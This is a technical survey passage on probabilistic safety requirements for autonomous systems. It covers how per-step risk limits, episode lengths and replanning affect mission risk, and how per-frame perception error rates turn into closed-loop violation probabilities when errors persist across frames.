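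Computing a joint probability exactly requires integrating over many dimensions, so engineers commonly use the union bound to split the allowed risk into individual constraints. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) divides the risk equally. With 50 steps and four conditions per step, a joint risk of 1% becomes 0.005% for each condition at each step. Wang and Gros object that this allows practically no risk on long missions, because it ignores the tendency of violations to occur together. On robot paths like those Janson, Schmerling and Pavone tested, a planner that held the sum of the individual risks to 1% would keep much further from obstacles than a true risk of 1% requires.

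Even for a single step, the requirement depends on what information the controller has when it computes the probability. *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger, 2023) compares two kinds of controller. Computing the probability from the initial state gives a marginal limit, while computing it from the latest measured state gives something closer to a hazard limit.

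Using the latest state can be so strict that the required probability has no effect. Suppose a gust changes a drone's speed at once but its position only a step later, so nothing random can happen to the position within one step. The controller that Köhler and colleagues analyse treats only the first disturbance as random and guards against the worst case for all later ones, so it must plan for the worst gusts whether the requirement is 90% or 99.9%. A controller that uses the initial state avoids this problem but can't relax its constraints when the gusts turn out to be mild, which makes it the more cautious of the two when the required probability is close to 100%.

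*Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC* (2024) states a limit on the violation probability at each moment, but treats it as a limit on the average rate of violations over time. The concentrated system meets the per-moment limit with $p$ = 1%, but breaks the average-rate limit on every defective machine.

### Matching the limit to the harm

A car crash ends the run, so a long-run rate has little meaning and an episode limit is the natural choice. If every run stops at its first violation, $N_T$ is either 0 or 1, and the expected count equals the chance of any violation.

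Brief lane departures can happen repeatedly in one trip, so a count or rate may describe the harm better than an episode limit. Under an episode limit, a trip with one departure counts the same as a trip with fifty. A count limit distinguishes those trips, but ten departures in one trip still count the same as one departure in each of ten trips. If clustered departures are especially dangerous, the specification needs a separate limit on them.

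A limit on the average rate of violations suits indoor temperature. Shi and Jones cite a European standard that allows a building to be outside its comfort range for 5% of the time. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, built a heating and cooling controller around such a limit. The controller keeps a running balance that rises a little at every step and falls by a larger amount at each violation. As the balance falls, the controller prepares for larger disturbances. In four simulated buildings, the version with a 5% limit used 11.2% to 30.1% less energy than the default controllers, and the team also tested the method in an occupied campus building. A 5% limit over a year would by itself permit 18 uncomfortable days in a row, which may be acceptable in an office but not in a hospital ward.

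### Episodes of random length

When trips vary in length, an average over them can hide what happens on the long ones. With a constant hazard of 10⁻⁴ per step, about 2.7% of trips are free of violations if every trip lasts 36,000 steps. If half the trips last 1,000 steps and half last 71,000, the mean length is the same, but 45% of trips are free of violations. Fewer than one in a thousand of the long trips finishes without a violation. An episode limit therefore needs a stated trip length or mix of lengths.

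Discounting, which is common in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, can also be interpreted as a random run length. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 weights a violation at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later violations count less. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that the discounted and undiscounted forms agree when the run length follows a geometric distribution. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

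If the run has a fixed length instead, discounting can weaken the guarantee a great deal. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a drone. Training directly on an episode limit tended to stall, possibly because each run yields only one yes-or-no signal, so they charged a cost at each step. They prove that without discounting, their cost constraint keeps the episode risk below the target $\delta$. With discounting, the limit becomes

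$$\delta \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}}$$

for an episode of $n$ steps. The humanoid's ten-second episodes have 500 steps. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, a target of 1% would guarantee only that the episode risk is below about 30%, because a violation at the last step would weigh about 150 times less than one at the first. Mestres and colleagues also give a tighter cost threshold that restores the original guarantee but makes the controller more cautious.

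### Restarting the clock

The strength of an episode limit depends on the rule for when an episode begins. Wang, Jing and colleagues define safety over a window that always starts at the present moment. Suppose a car has, at every moment, at least a 99% chance of getting through the next 100 steps, or ten seconds, without a violation. An hour contains 360 of these windows end to end, so the chance of a violation-free hour could be as low as 0.99³⁶⁰, or 2.7%, even though the car meets its requirement throughout.

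Replanning can make this much worse if the 99% applies to each plan and not to what the car does. Suppose all of the 1% risk in each 100-step plan falls in the first step. The controller carries out that step, discards the rest and makes a new plan, which is also allowed a 1% risk. Every plan meets the limit, but the car runs a 1% risk at every step, and its chance of getting through ten seconds safely is about 37%.

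Restarting the clock also changes the assumed starting state. Mestres and colleagues report the share of ten-second training episodes that contain a violation. An engineer extending this figure to an hour would have to assume that each ten-second stretch starts as safely as a training episode, but a robot that ends one stretch off balance starts the next one off balance.

The remedy is to track risk across the whole mission. Wang and Gros prove that under a fixed plan, the chance of finishing safely stays constant on average, if runs that have already had a violation count as zero. In a single run, that chance can fall well below its starting value, for example after a strong gust. Requiring the original 99% again at every step could therefore be impossible to meet after bad luck, and would allow too much new risk after good luck.

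Their controller instead computes the chance of finishing safely from the current state under the old plan, and accepts a new plan only if its chance is at least a set fraction of the old plan's. The old plan always qualifies, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. The fractions multiply over the mission. If the first plan has a 99.5% chance of success, the target is 99% and the mission has 100 steps, each of the 99 replans may lower the chance of success by about 0.005% of its current value.

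*PRO-SPECT* (2026), a planner for teams of drones and ground vehicles, also adjusts the risk allowance when it replans. It accounts for the success probabilities of the tours beyond its current planning horizon, which preserves the limit for the whole mission whenever it replans.

Wang and Gros's method requires every plan to reach the end of the mission, and they left shorter planning horizons to future work. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) also lists mission-wide safety as future work.

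## How single-frame errors become violations in a closed loop

A perception error does harm only by changing the controller's commands and, through them, how the machine moves. Engineers therefore need a model of the whole loop to estimate the probability of a violation during a run from an error rate measured on images. They often build one by replacing the camera and the perception network with a table of error probabilities.

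### Why frame accuracy is not the hazard

Frame accuracy counts every wrong output equally, but errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, give the example of a motor that keeps a pendulum upright using a network's estimate of the pendulum's angle. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side and the estimate is off by 0.2 radians. If the estimate is 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the estimate is zero, the motor does not push and the pendulum keeps falling.

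The effect of an error also depends on when it happens. Corso and colleagues also studied a simulated aircraft that detects other aircraft by camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. Missing another aircraft matters most when there is just enough time left to escape, and makes no difference once a collision is unavoidable. False alarms do not raise the risk of collision in their model. They trained the detector on more images from the critical situations and penalised risky errors more heavily, which reduced near mid-air collisions by 37%.

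Errors also change the machine's state, so a harmless error can put the machine in a state where the next error is dangerous. A model of the loop has to account for these changes.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues set out such a model in their 2023 study of TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing airplane's position and heading. A violation is a distance of more than 8 metres from the centre line or a heading more than 35 degrees off it. They built the model in four steps:

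1. They divided the permitted positions into five classes (centre, near left, near right, far left and far right) and the headings into three (straight, left and right). "Centre" means within 1.6 metres of the line and "straight" means within about 12 degrees of it.
2. They arranged the counts from the 11,108 test images in a table, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities.
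3. They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the airplane. In each state, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the table, looks up the controller's action for that pair, and looks up where the action takes the airplane. The result is a Markov chain.
4. They used PRISM, a program called a model checker, to compute the probability that the chain reaches a violation within $N$ steps.

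The network classifies the position correctly for 62.39% of the images and the heading correctly for 69.99%. None of the images shows an airplane already in violation, but the chain can still reach a violation through a series of wrong turns. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size.

### The first steps by hand

The airplane starts on the centre line, heading straight. In that state, the network's estimates have these probabilities:

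| Estimated position | Probability | Estimated heading | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.842 | Straight | 0.675 |
| Near left | 0.010 | Left | 0.304 |
| Near right | 0.148 | Right | 0.021 |

The model treats the two estimates as independent, so both are right with probability 0.842 × 0.675, or about 57%. The controller turns right if the airplane seems to be on the line but pointing left. It also turns right if the airplane seems to be left of the line, unless it also seems to be pointing right. The probability of a right turn is therefore

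$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) \approx 0.266.$$

The same method gives a probability of 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight. The probability of going straight is higher than the probability that both estimates are correct because some errors cancel. For example, if the estimates wrongly place the airplane to the right of the line and pointing left, the controller still goes straight, which is the correct action.

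No action breaks a limit from this starting state, so the hazard at the first step is zero, even though at least one of the two estimates is wrong 43% of the time.

After a right turn, the airplane is right of the line and pointing right. Another right turn would break the heading limit. In this state, the network puts the position at the centre with probability 0.339 and to the left with probability 0.001. It gives the heading as left with probability 0.107 and straight with probability 0.377. The probability of the second right turn is

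$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times (0.377 + 0.107) \approx 0.037.$$

The probability of both right turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row would also break the limit, but the probability of that is about five in a million because the network almost always recognises a left heading.

The hazard keeps rising at the third step. After the first right turn, the controller may also hold its course (probability 0.199), which takes the airplane to the far right of the taxiway. From there, the chance of a violation at the next step is almost 20%. Averaged over every state the airplane could be in by then, the hazard at the third step is about 1.7%, up from zero at the first step and 1% at the second, even though the error table is the same at all three.

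Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different chances of a violation. In the table, the network gives the heading as left in 211 of the 1,972 images where the airplane points right. If it gave the heading as straight in those 211 images instead, it would still be wrong and its accuracy would stay at 69.99%, but the chance of a violation within two steps would fall from about 1% to about 0.013%.

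Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard, which checks the network's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass, and on those the network's accuracy is 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. Using the error probabilities for these images, the calculated chance of a violation within two steps is 0.43%, less than half the original figure. Most of the reduction comes from fewer of the mistakes that cause the second right turn. The network now classifies a right heading as left in 4.8% of images, down from 10.7%.

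### Longer runs and changing light

PRISM analyses the guarded system for $N$ = 30 in less than a tenth of a second, but it treats the error probabilities as exact, when they are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a second tool, FACT, to calculate a confidence interval for the violation probability. FACT writes that probability as a formula in the unknown error probabilities, then searches for its highest and lowest values. The formula quickly becomes unmanageable, and within a two-hour time limit they could not get beyond $N$ = 4. That covers only three movements of the airplane, because the model's step counter starts at 1. Even for these short runs, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test images.

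In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analyse longer runs in blocks of 20 steps. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and build a separate chain for each. Heading accuracy is 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. If the airplane has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and straight, the chance of a violation within 40 steps is at most 3.0% in bright light and at most 55.1% in the dark.

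The kind of error changes along with the accuracy. In the dark images of an airplane on the line and heading straight, the network classifies both position and heading correctly 499 times, but 621 times it classifies the position correctly and the heading as left. The controller responds to that error with an unnecessary right turn, which is the first move in the worked example.

To combine blocks, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the airplane's possible states that, if it holds at the start of a block, limits the chance of a violation during the block to at most $\epsilon$. The condition must also hold again at the end of the block for the runs without a violation. The earlier hazard argument, applied to blocks instead of steps, then shows that the chance of a violation over $k$ blocks is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$.

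In bright light, they find such a condition for $\epsilon$ = 1%, which limits the risk over ten blocks (200 steps) to 9.6%. If the light can be bright or dark in any order, they prove a bound with $\epsilon$ = 30.6%, which only limits the risk over ten blocks to about 97%.

### Intervals instead of single error rates

In their emergency-braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues build uncertainty about error rates into the model by dividing the distance to the obstacle into bands and giving each band a range of possible detection probabilities.

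The range starts as a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the network detects the obstacle in $k$ of $n$ images from a band, the interval is

$$\Bigl[B^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\bigr),\; B^{-1}\bigl(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $B^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. The interval contains the true average detection probability at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time, even when $n$ is small. If the network detects the obstacle in all 100 images from a band, the 95% interval runs from 96.4% to 100%. At the 99.75% confidence that each of 20 bands needs, the lower end drops to 93.5%.

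To allow for changes within the band, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the detections at all distances. They measure how much the curve changes across the band and extend the interval by that amount at each end. In their simulated example, the detection probability falls from 50% at 35 metres to about 38% at 40 metres, so the interval for a five-metre band there must extend about 12 percentage points further at each end. A one-metre band would add only 2.5 points at each end, but it would contain fewer images, so the original interval would be wider.

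The result is an interval Markov decision process, a chain whose transition probabilities can take any value within given ranges. From these ranges, a model checker computes the lowest and highest possible probabilities of avoiding a violation. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between the two, at the confidence level chosen for the data.

The proof requires the models of the controller and the car to include everything the real ones can do. It also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each band as the true detection probability does. The paper reports that this second assumption largely held in its experiments and leaves the theory to future work. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance, so it would not fit a detector that does unusually badly at one particular distance.

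The test case was a car that starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. With a simulated detector whose true detection probabilities were known, the computed range contained the observed probability of avoiding a violation at every band width tested. Without the enlargement, it did so only for very narrow bands. With the enlargement, wide bands gave valid but very conservative ranges.

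They then used a real network, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They built the model from 181,000 detection results, collected by driving towards a parked car at a constant speed. With the braking system on, the car crashed in 330 of 500 separate runs, which puts the true chance of a collision between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The range from the full method was consistent with this at every band width, while a model that treated the measured detection rates as exact was never consistent with it.

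A valid range can still be too wide to be useful. Peper and colleagues built an interval model of a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The vehicle succeeded in every test run under the conditions used to build the model, but the model guaranteed only a 58% chance of success.

The guarantee is cautious in large part because the model divides the space into cells and must allow for every movement possible from anywhere in a cell. The model allowed about five times as many transitions as the real system made. In a separate test, reducing the cell width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%.

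Peper and colleagues also checked whether the model still fitted after the noise changed. For each cell, they used new data to calculate the probability that the true error rates lay within the model's intervals. The median probability over all cells was between 65% and 78% when conditions had not changed, and zero in ten environments where the estimates had become heavily biased. The median separates these two cases well, but it can be high even when the model fits poorly in up to half the cells, possibly including those where errors are most dangerous. Their theorem for new environments uses the lowest probability over all cells instead.

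### A fresh draw at every step

All these models share an assumption: once the state is known, the history of earlier errors says nothing more about the next one. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{s}_t \mid s_t, \text{history}) = P(\hat{s}_t \mid s_t).$$

Each frame's error is then drawn independently from the table row for the current state. Errors can still cluster, because one error may move the machine into a state where errors are more common. But if the car is at the same distance in two successive frames, a miss in the first does not make a miss in the second more likely.

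Each model assumes independence in a different form. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent. In the braking study, the chance of detection depends only on the distance. Peper and colleagues redraw the light, the weather and everything else that affects the image at every step. Watson and colleagues relax the assumption by keeping the light the same throughout a block, but they still draw the errors within a block independently. For comparison, they built a chain that chooses between bright and dark at random at every step, as a single table for all the images implies. Its chance of a violation within 40 steps was 30.7%, which is far too high for a run in bright light and far too low for one in the dark.

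More data does not remove the assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame. A confidence interval allows for uncertainty about how often errors occur, but not about whether they come in succession. An interval model would still be valid if the chance of an error, given everything that had happened so far, always stayed inside the interval. In thick fog, that chance could easily fall outside it.

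The assumption that errors are independent matters most when a violation takes many errors in a row. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a braking system that detects obstacles in 99% of frames, runs at 20 frames per second and crashes only if it misses an obstacle for a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

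Innes and Ramamoorthy also simulated a car that follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and must brake when the car in front stops. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crashes, so they made misses more common in the simulation and corrected for this afterwards. This gave an estimated crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation also multiplies the probabilities of the individual misses.

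These numbers are too small to confirm by driving, so they are only as reliable as the assumption behind them. Without that assumption, the crash probability in the 20-frame example could be as high as the 1% miss rate, if the detector always missed either all 20 frames or none.

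## Errors that persist across consecutive frames

A detector that misses an obstacle in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because the two frames are nearly identical. For a given average error rate, this persistence makes error-free stretches longer and long strings of errors far more common. Whether it raises or lowers the risk depends mainly on how many errors in a row it takes to cause a violation.

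### Why errors cluster

At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so nearby frames look similar. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) uses this similarity to find a detector's mistakes, by checking whether its detections in one frame match those in neighbouring frames. This check works best on brief errors, because an object that the detector misses in every frame produces no mismatch.

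*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one recorded drive, the paper's laser-based detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs laser light. In another, the detector repeatedly reports a vehicle where there is only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles, until the viewing angle changes.

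Some errors last much longer. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three perception systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. One system missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Another reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds.

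These cases are illustrative, so they don't show how common such errors are. Kaul and colleagues also count an object as missed if the system places its centre more than two metres from the true position. A "miss" that lasts many frames could therefore be a steady position error that a planner can tolerate.

Their results show that a count of errors can be misleading. On nuScenes, a system using the tracker AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172). But its phantom cars lasted longer, and the total speed a car would lose by braking for them was about 50% higher.

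Published figures for the correlation between a detector's errors in successive frames are hard to find. *Following the Flow* (2026), which presents a detector for small objects, reports a closely related measure, the longest run of consecutive misses for each object. Many tracking programs still assume that misses are independent from frame to frame. In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) applied the standard model that makes this assumption to pedestrian videos, with a constant detection probability of 52.9% per frame. They found a mismatch between the model and the data, though the model's many other assumptions could contribute to it.

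### A sticky-error model

A two-state Markov chain is the simplest model of persistent errors. In each frame the detector either hits or misses, and the chance of a miss depends only on what happened in the frame before. Suppose the detector misses 1% of frames on average, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9. Strings of misses must begin as often as they end, so the probability $q$ of a miss after a hit satisfies

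$$0.99\,q = 0.01 \times 0.1, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.00101.$$

A string of misses lasts ten frames on average, or one second at ten frames per second. The gaps between strings last 990 frames on average, or 99 seconds.

If any miss is a violation, persistence helps. The chance of getting through 1,000 frames without a miss is

$$0.99 \times (1-q)^{999} \approx 0.36,$$

while for independent misses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. In a run that is still clean, every frame after the first follows a hit, so the hazard is about 0.1%, a tenth of the marginal miss rate.

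When a violation requires ten misses in a row, persistence makes violations far more likely. In an hour of 36,000 frames, about 36 strings of misses begin. Each reaches ten frames with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the expected number of strings that long is about 14. If misses were independent, the expected number would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

| Misses in a row needed for a violation | Expected strings per hour, sticky misses | Expected strings per hour, independent misses |
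|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 356 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 14 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 20 | 4.9 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The effect reverses when a violation requires two or more misses instead of one. Each additional required miss makes a violation 100 times rarer if misses are independent, but only 10% rarer in the sticky model.

Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a braking system that crashes after 20 misses in a row. If misses are independent and occur in 1% of frames, the crash probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. In the sticky model, where a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14%, although the average miss rate is still 1%.

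### Conditions that last for a whole run

Fog or a dirty lens can last for an entire trip. Let $P$ be the chance of a violation at each step under the conditions of a particular trip, and suppose that steps are independent once those conditions are fixed. The chance of a violation-free trip, averaged over all trips, is then $E[(1-P)^T]$, and

$$E\bigl[(1-P)^T\bigr] \ge \bigl(1-E[P]\bigr)^T.$$

The inequality holds because the graph of $(1-x)^T$ curves upward. The average height of two points on such a curve is never below the curve's height midway between them. Jensen's inequality extends this to any weighted average.

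For example, suppose the chance of a violation is 10⁻⁵ per step in clear weather and 10⁻³ in fog, and 1% of hour-long trips take place in fog. The average is 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ per step. Applying this average to every trip gives a 49% chance of a violation-free hour, but 69% of trips are actually violation-free.

Half of the foggy trips have a violation within about 70 seconds, and almost none finish the hour without one. Nearly all the violation-free trips are in clear weather, where a trip has a 70% chance of finishing the hour without a violation.

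The mixture also makes the whole fleet's hazard fall with time, from 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵ within ten minutes. It falls because nearly all the trips in fog have had a violation by then. As in the fleet with the rare defect, no car has become safer, but an engineer who saw only the fleet's figures could think the system settles down after a risky start.

When a violation requires several errors in a row, a condition that lasts across frames raises the average risk. The detector from the first section misses half of all frames in fog and none in clear air, and fog occurs on 2% of trips. The chance that it misses ten given frames in a row is 0.02 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 51,000. If the misses were independent at the same average rate of 1%, the chance would be 10⁻²⁰.

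### The effective size of a test set

Persistence also makes a test set less informative than its number of frames suggests. If the detector missed an obstacle in the last frame, another miss in the next adds little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would estimate the error rate equally well. In the two-state chain, the correlation between neighbouring frames is $\lambda = 0.9 - q \approx 0.899$, and for a long recording of $n$ frames

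$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

In estimating the miss rate, 10,000 consecutive frames are equivalent to about 530 independent frames. The standard error is therefore 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for 10,000 independent frames. To match that precision at a 1% miss rate, a test needs about 188,000 consecutive frames, or more than five hours of video.

A test with no misses can be especially misleading when errors persist across frames. If misses are independent, a detector with a 1% miss rate has only a 5% chance of processing 300 frames without a miss, so a clean result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. In the sticky model, the same detector has a 73% chance of a clean result over 300 consecutive frames.

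Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, allow for correlation between consecutive frames by counting one frame for every one to ten metres driven, an assumption they call ad hoc. One advantage is that frames recorded while the car waits at a red light add nothing to the count. Even with this reduction, they estimate that directly proving better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames.

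Even frames that are far apart are not independent if the weather or lighting stays the same. If 2% of drives have fog, a test of 50 drives has a 36% chance of including no fog at all. The detector that fails only in fog would then have a measured miss rate of zero no matter how many frames each drive contained, though testing more drives might reveal the problem.

### Simulations that vary the length of misses

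In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how the length of misses affects a complete driving system. They replaced the sensors and perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a perception error model. Such a model takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and passes on a version with errors, which avoids having to simulate camera images.

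In the first set of tests, the car approached a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light. Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain to control when the car could see the vehicle ahead. They varied the share of time the vehicle was visible from zero to 100% and the average time between changes in visibility up to ten seconds. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the misses mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each miss was short enough.

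A second test gave the opposite result. In every frame, the car detected a pedestrian crossing the road, but it sometimes failed to recognise that this was the same person as before. Each time, the system treated the pedestrian as a new object and lost its estimate of the person's speed. When the chance of such a loss approached 50% per frame, the system couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and didn't brake. Frequent short errors were dangerous here because the planner needed several good frames in a row to estimate motion.

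These tests used hand-picked error rates and durations. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues later estimated them in *PEM* (2023) by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings. They divided the area around the car into zones and gave each combination of zone and visibility level its own probabilities of moving between detection and non-detection. Where a zone had little data, they also used data from neighbouring zones.

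They then ran three traffic scenarios 500 times each with error models for a camera, for lidar (a laser scanner) and for a combination of sensors. With the camera model, the car failed to respond safely to a pedestrian stepping into the road because of the size of the camera's position errors, even though it detected the pedestrian about as often as with the other two. A model of when misses begin and end therefore covers only part of the risk, and this model also leaves out false detections.

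The closed-loop models in the previous section draw each error without regard to the last one. They could include persistence in the same way if the state recorded whether the last frame was a miss as well as where the car is. This would double the number of states, and estimating the extra probabilities would require frames in their original order, which a shuffled test set does not preserve.

The probabilities also depend on the frame rate. In the sticky model, a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 after a tenth of a second, but only 0.59 after half a second. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart. An engineer who measured 0.59 there and used it at ten frames per second would estimate that the average miss lasts about a quarter of a second, when it actually lasts one second.

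A single miss state may also be too simple. With an average miss of one second, the sticky model would produce a miss of 16 seconds about once in 500,000 hours. If some misses are brief and others last as long as the object is in view, the model needs a separate state for each kind.

### Safety requirements for sequences

Harm often comes from a sequence of errors, so a safety requirement can limit dangerous sequences directly. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for doing this in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The template connects a limit on crashes to limits on errors in single frames.

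One method starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors and divides that limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a traffic situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle if it fails to see that vehicle, or misjudges its position, over several frames.

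For each pattern, engineers need limits on how often the situation arises, how often the error sequence occurs and how often a crash follows. They must also show that the list of dangerous sequences is complete. They then split the limit on error sequences by the conditions that affect perception, and from there derive limits on the types of error in single frames. Developers can test these single-frame limits on labelled images.

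Persistence matters in the step from sequences to single frames. One of the paper's example patterns is the detector missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. Suppose the detector misses such objects in 1% of frames. In a ten-frame sequence, the chance of three or more misses is about 0.011% if misses are independent and about 1.4% in the sticky model.

If misses can depend on each other in any way, the chance of this pattern could be as high as 3.3%. Ten frames contain 0.1 misses on average, and every sequence that fits the pattern contains at least three, so at most one sequence in 30 can fit it.

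The requirements for the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. A detector with a 1% miss rate would easily meet this limit if its misses were independent, because only 0.1% of sequences would contain two or more. In the sticky model, where a miss tends to carry over to the next image, the figure is about 1.2%, so the same detector would narrowly fail.

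### Tracking through a gap

A tracker combines detections over time and can predict where an object is while the detector misses it. If a tracker correctly fills in the first five frames of every gap, a violation takes 15 misses in a row instead of ten. In the sticky model, this lowers the expected number of strings of misses long enough to cause a violation from 14 per hour to about eight. Lowering it to one per 100 hours would require the tracker to fill in the first 69 frames of every gap, or almost seven seconds.

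Current trackers struggle with much shorter gaps. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same pedestrian detections from a mobile robot's recordings. For gaps that followed at least half a second of continuous detection, they checked whether each tracker kept the right person in roughly the right place throughout.

After one second without detections, the best tracker, SimpleTrack, was still correct in 45.4% of gaps. The paper's own tracker was correct in 37.0%, and the other five were each correct in less than 1%. A version of the paper's tracker that received the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8%, so better motion prediction could help a great deal.

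The scores are low partly because many trackers are designed to stop reporting an object soon after losing it. Some still recognised the person afterwards. Fast-Poly kept a correct position through only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but recovered the person's identity after 78.9% of them. This helps once the person is visible again, but a robot that has to avoid someone needs a position during the gap.

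SimpleTrack was also too slow for the robot computer in the test, typically processing about two frames per second against a target of ten. The test covers only people the detector had already found, so it does not measure how trackers perform on people the detector has never found.

A tracker can drop an object too early if it treats misses as independent. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a vehicle with a 99.9% probability of existing and a detector that misses 5% of the time. After three misses in a row, a standard tracker lowers the vehicle's probability of existing to 11%, because three independent misses of a real vehicle would be very unlikely.

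The tracker can be given a hidden state for whether the object is currently detectable. It can then attribute the missed detections to a temporary loss of visibility, and the probability that the object exists stays at 87.5%. However, the tracker may take longer to drop a vehicle that has gone.

On ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles, the hidden state improved a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Keeping track of persistent false detections helped much more, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. These scores are averaged over all frames, so the benefit may be larger in the few long gaps that matter most for safety.

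### Adding a second detector

A second detector helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two detectors follow the sticky model independently, and a violation requires both to miss the same ten frames in a row. The expected number of violations falls from 14 per hour to about 0.1, which is still about one every ten hours.

Two detectors that look at the same scene are unlikely to be independent. If each misses with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss a given frame is

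$$\rho\,p(1-p) + p^2.$$

If two detectors each have a miss rate of $p$ = 1%, both miss 0.01% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated and about 0.6% of the time when the correlation is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector catches only about 40% of the first one's misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about this size between the errors of paired small neural networks trained to classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different training images, designs and starting weights, the correlation was 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs. Both tasks are simple and use single images, so the figures may not apply to road scenes.

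Training the networks to make different mistakes brought the correlation between their errors below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from over 91% to about 72%. A milder version, with a correlation of about 0.5, improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make the errors independent.

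Engineers sometimes hope to avoid enormous road tests by testing each detector separately and multiplying the failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the test data needed by a factor of more than 28,000 if the detectors' errors were independent, but by at most about 100 if the correlation were just 0.01. Proving that the correlation is low enough to justify the multiplication would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

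## Converting error rates per frame into failure rates per hour

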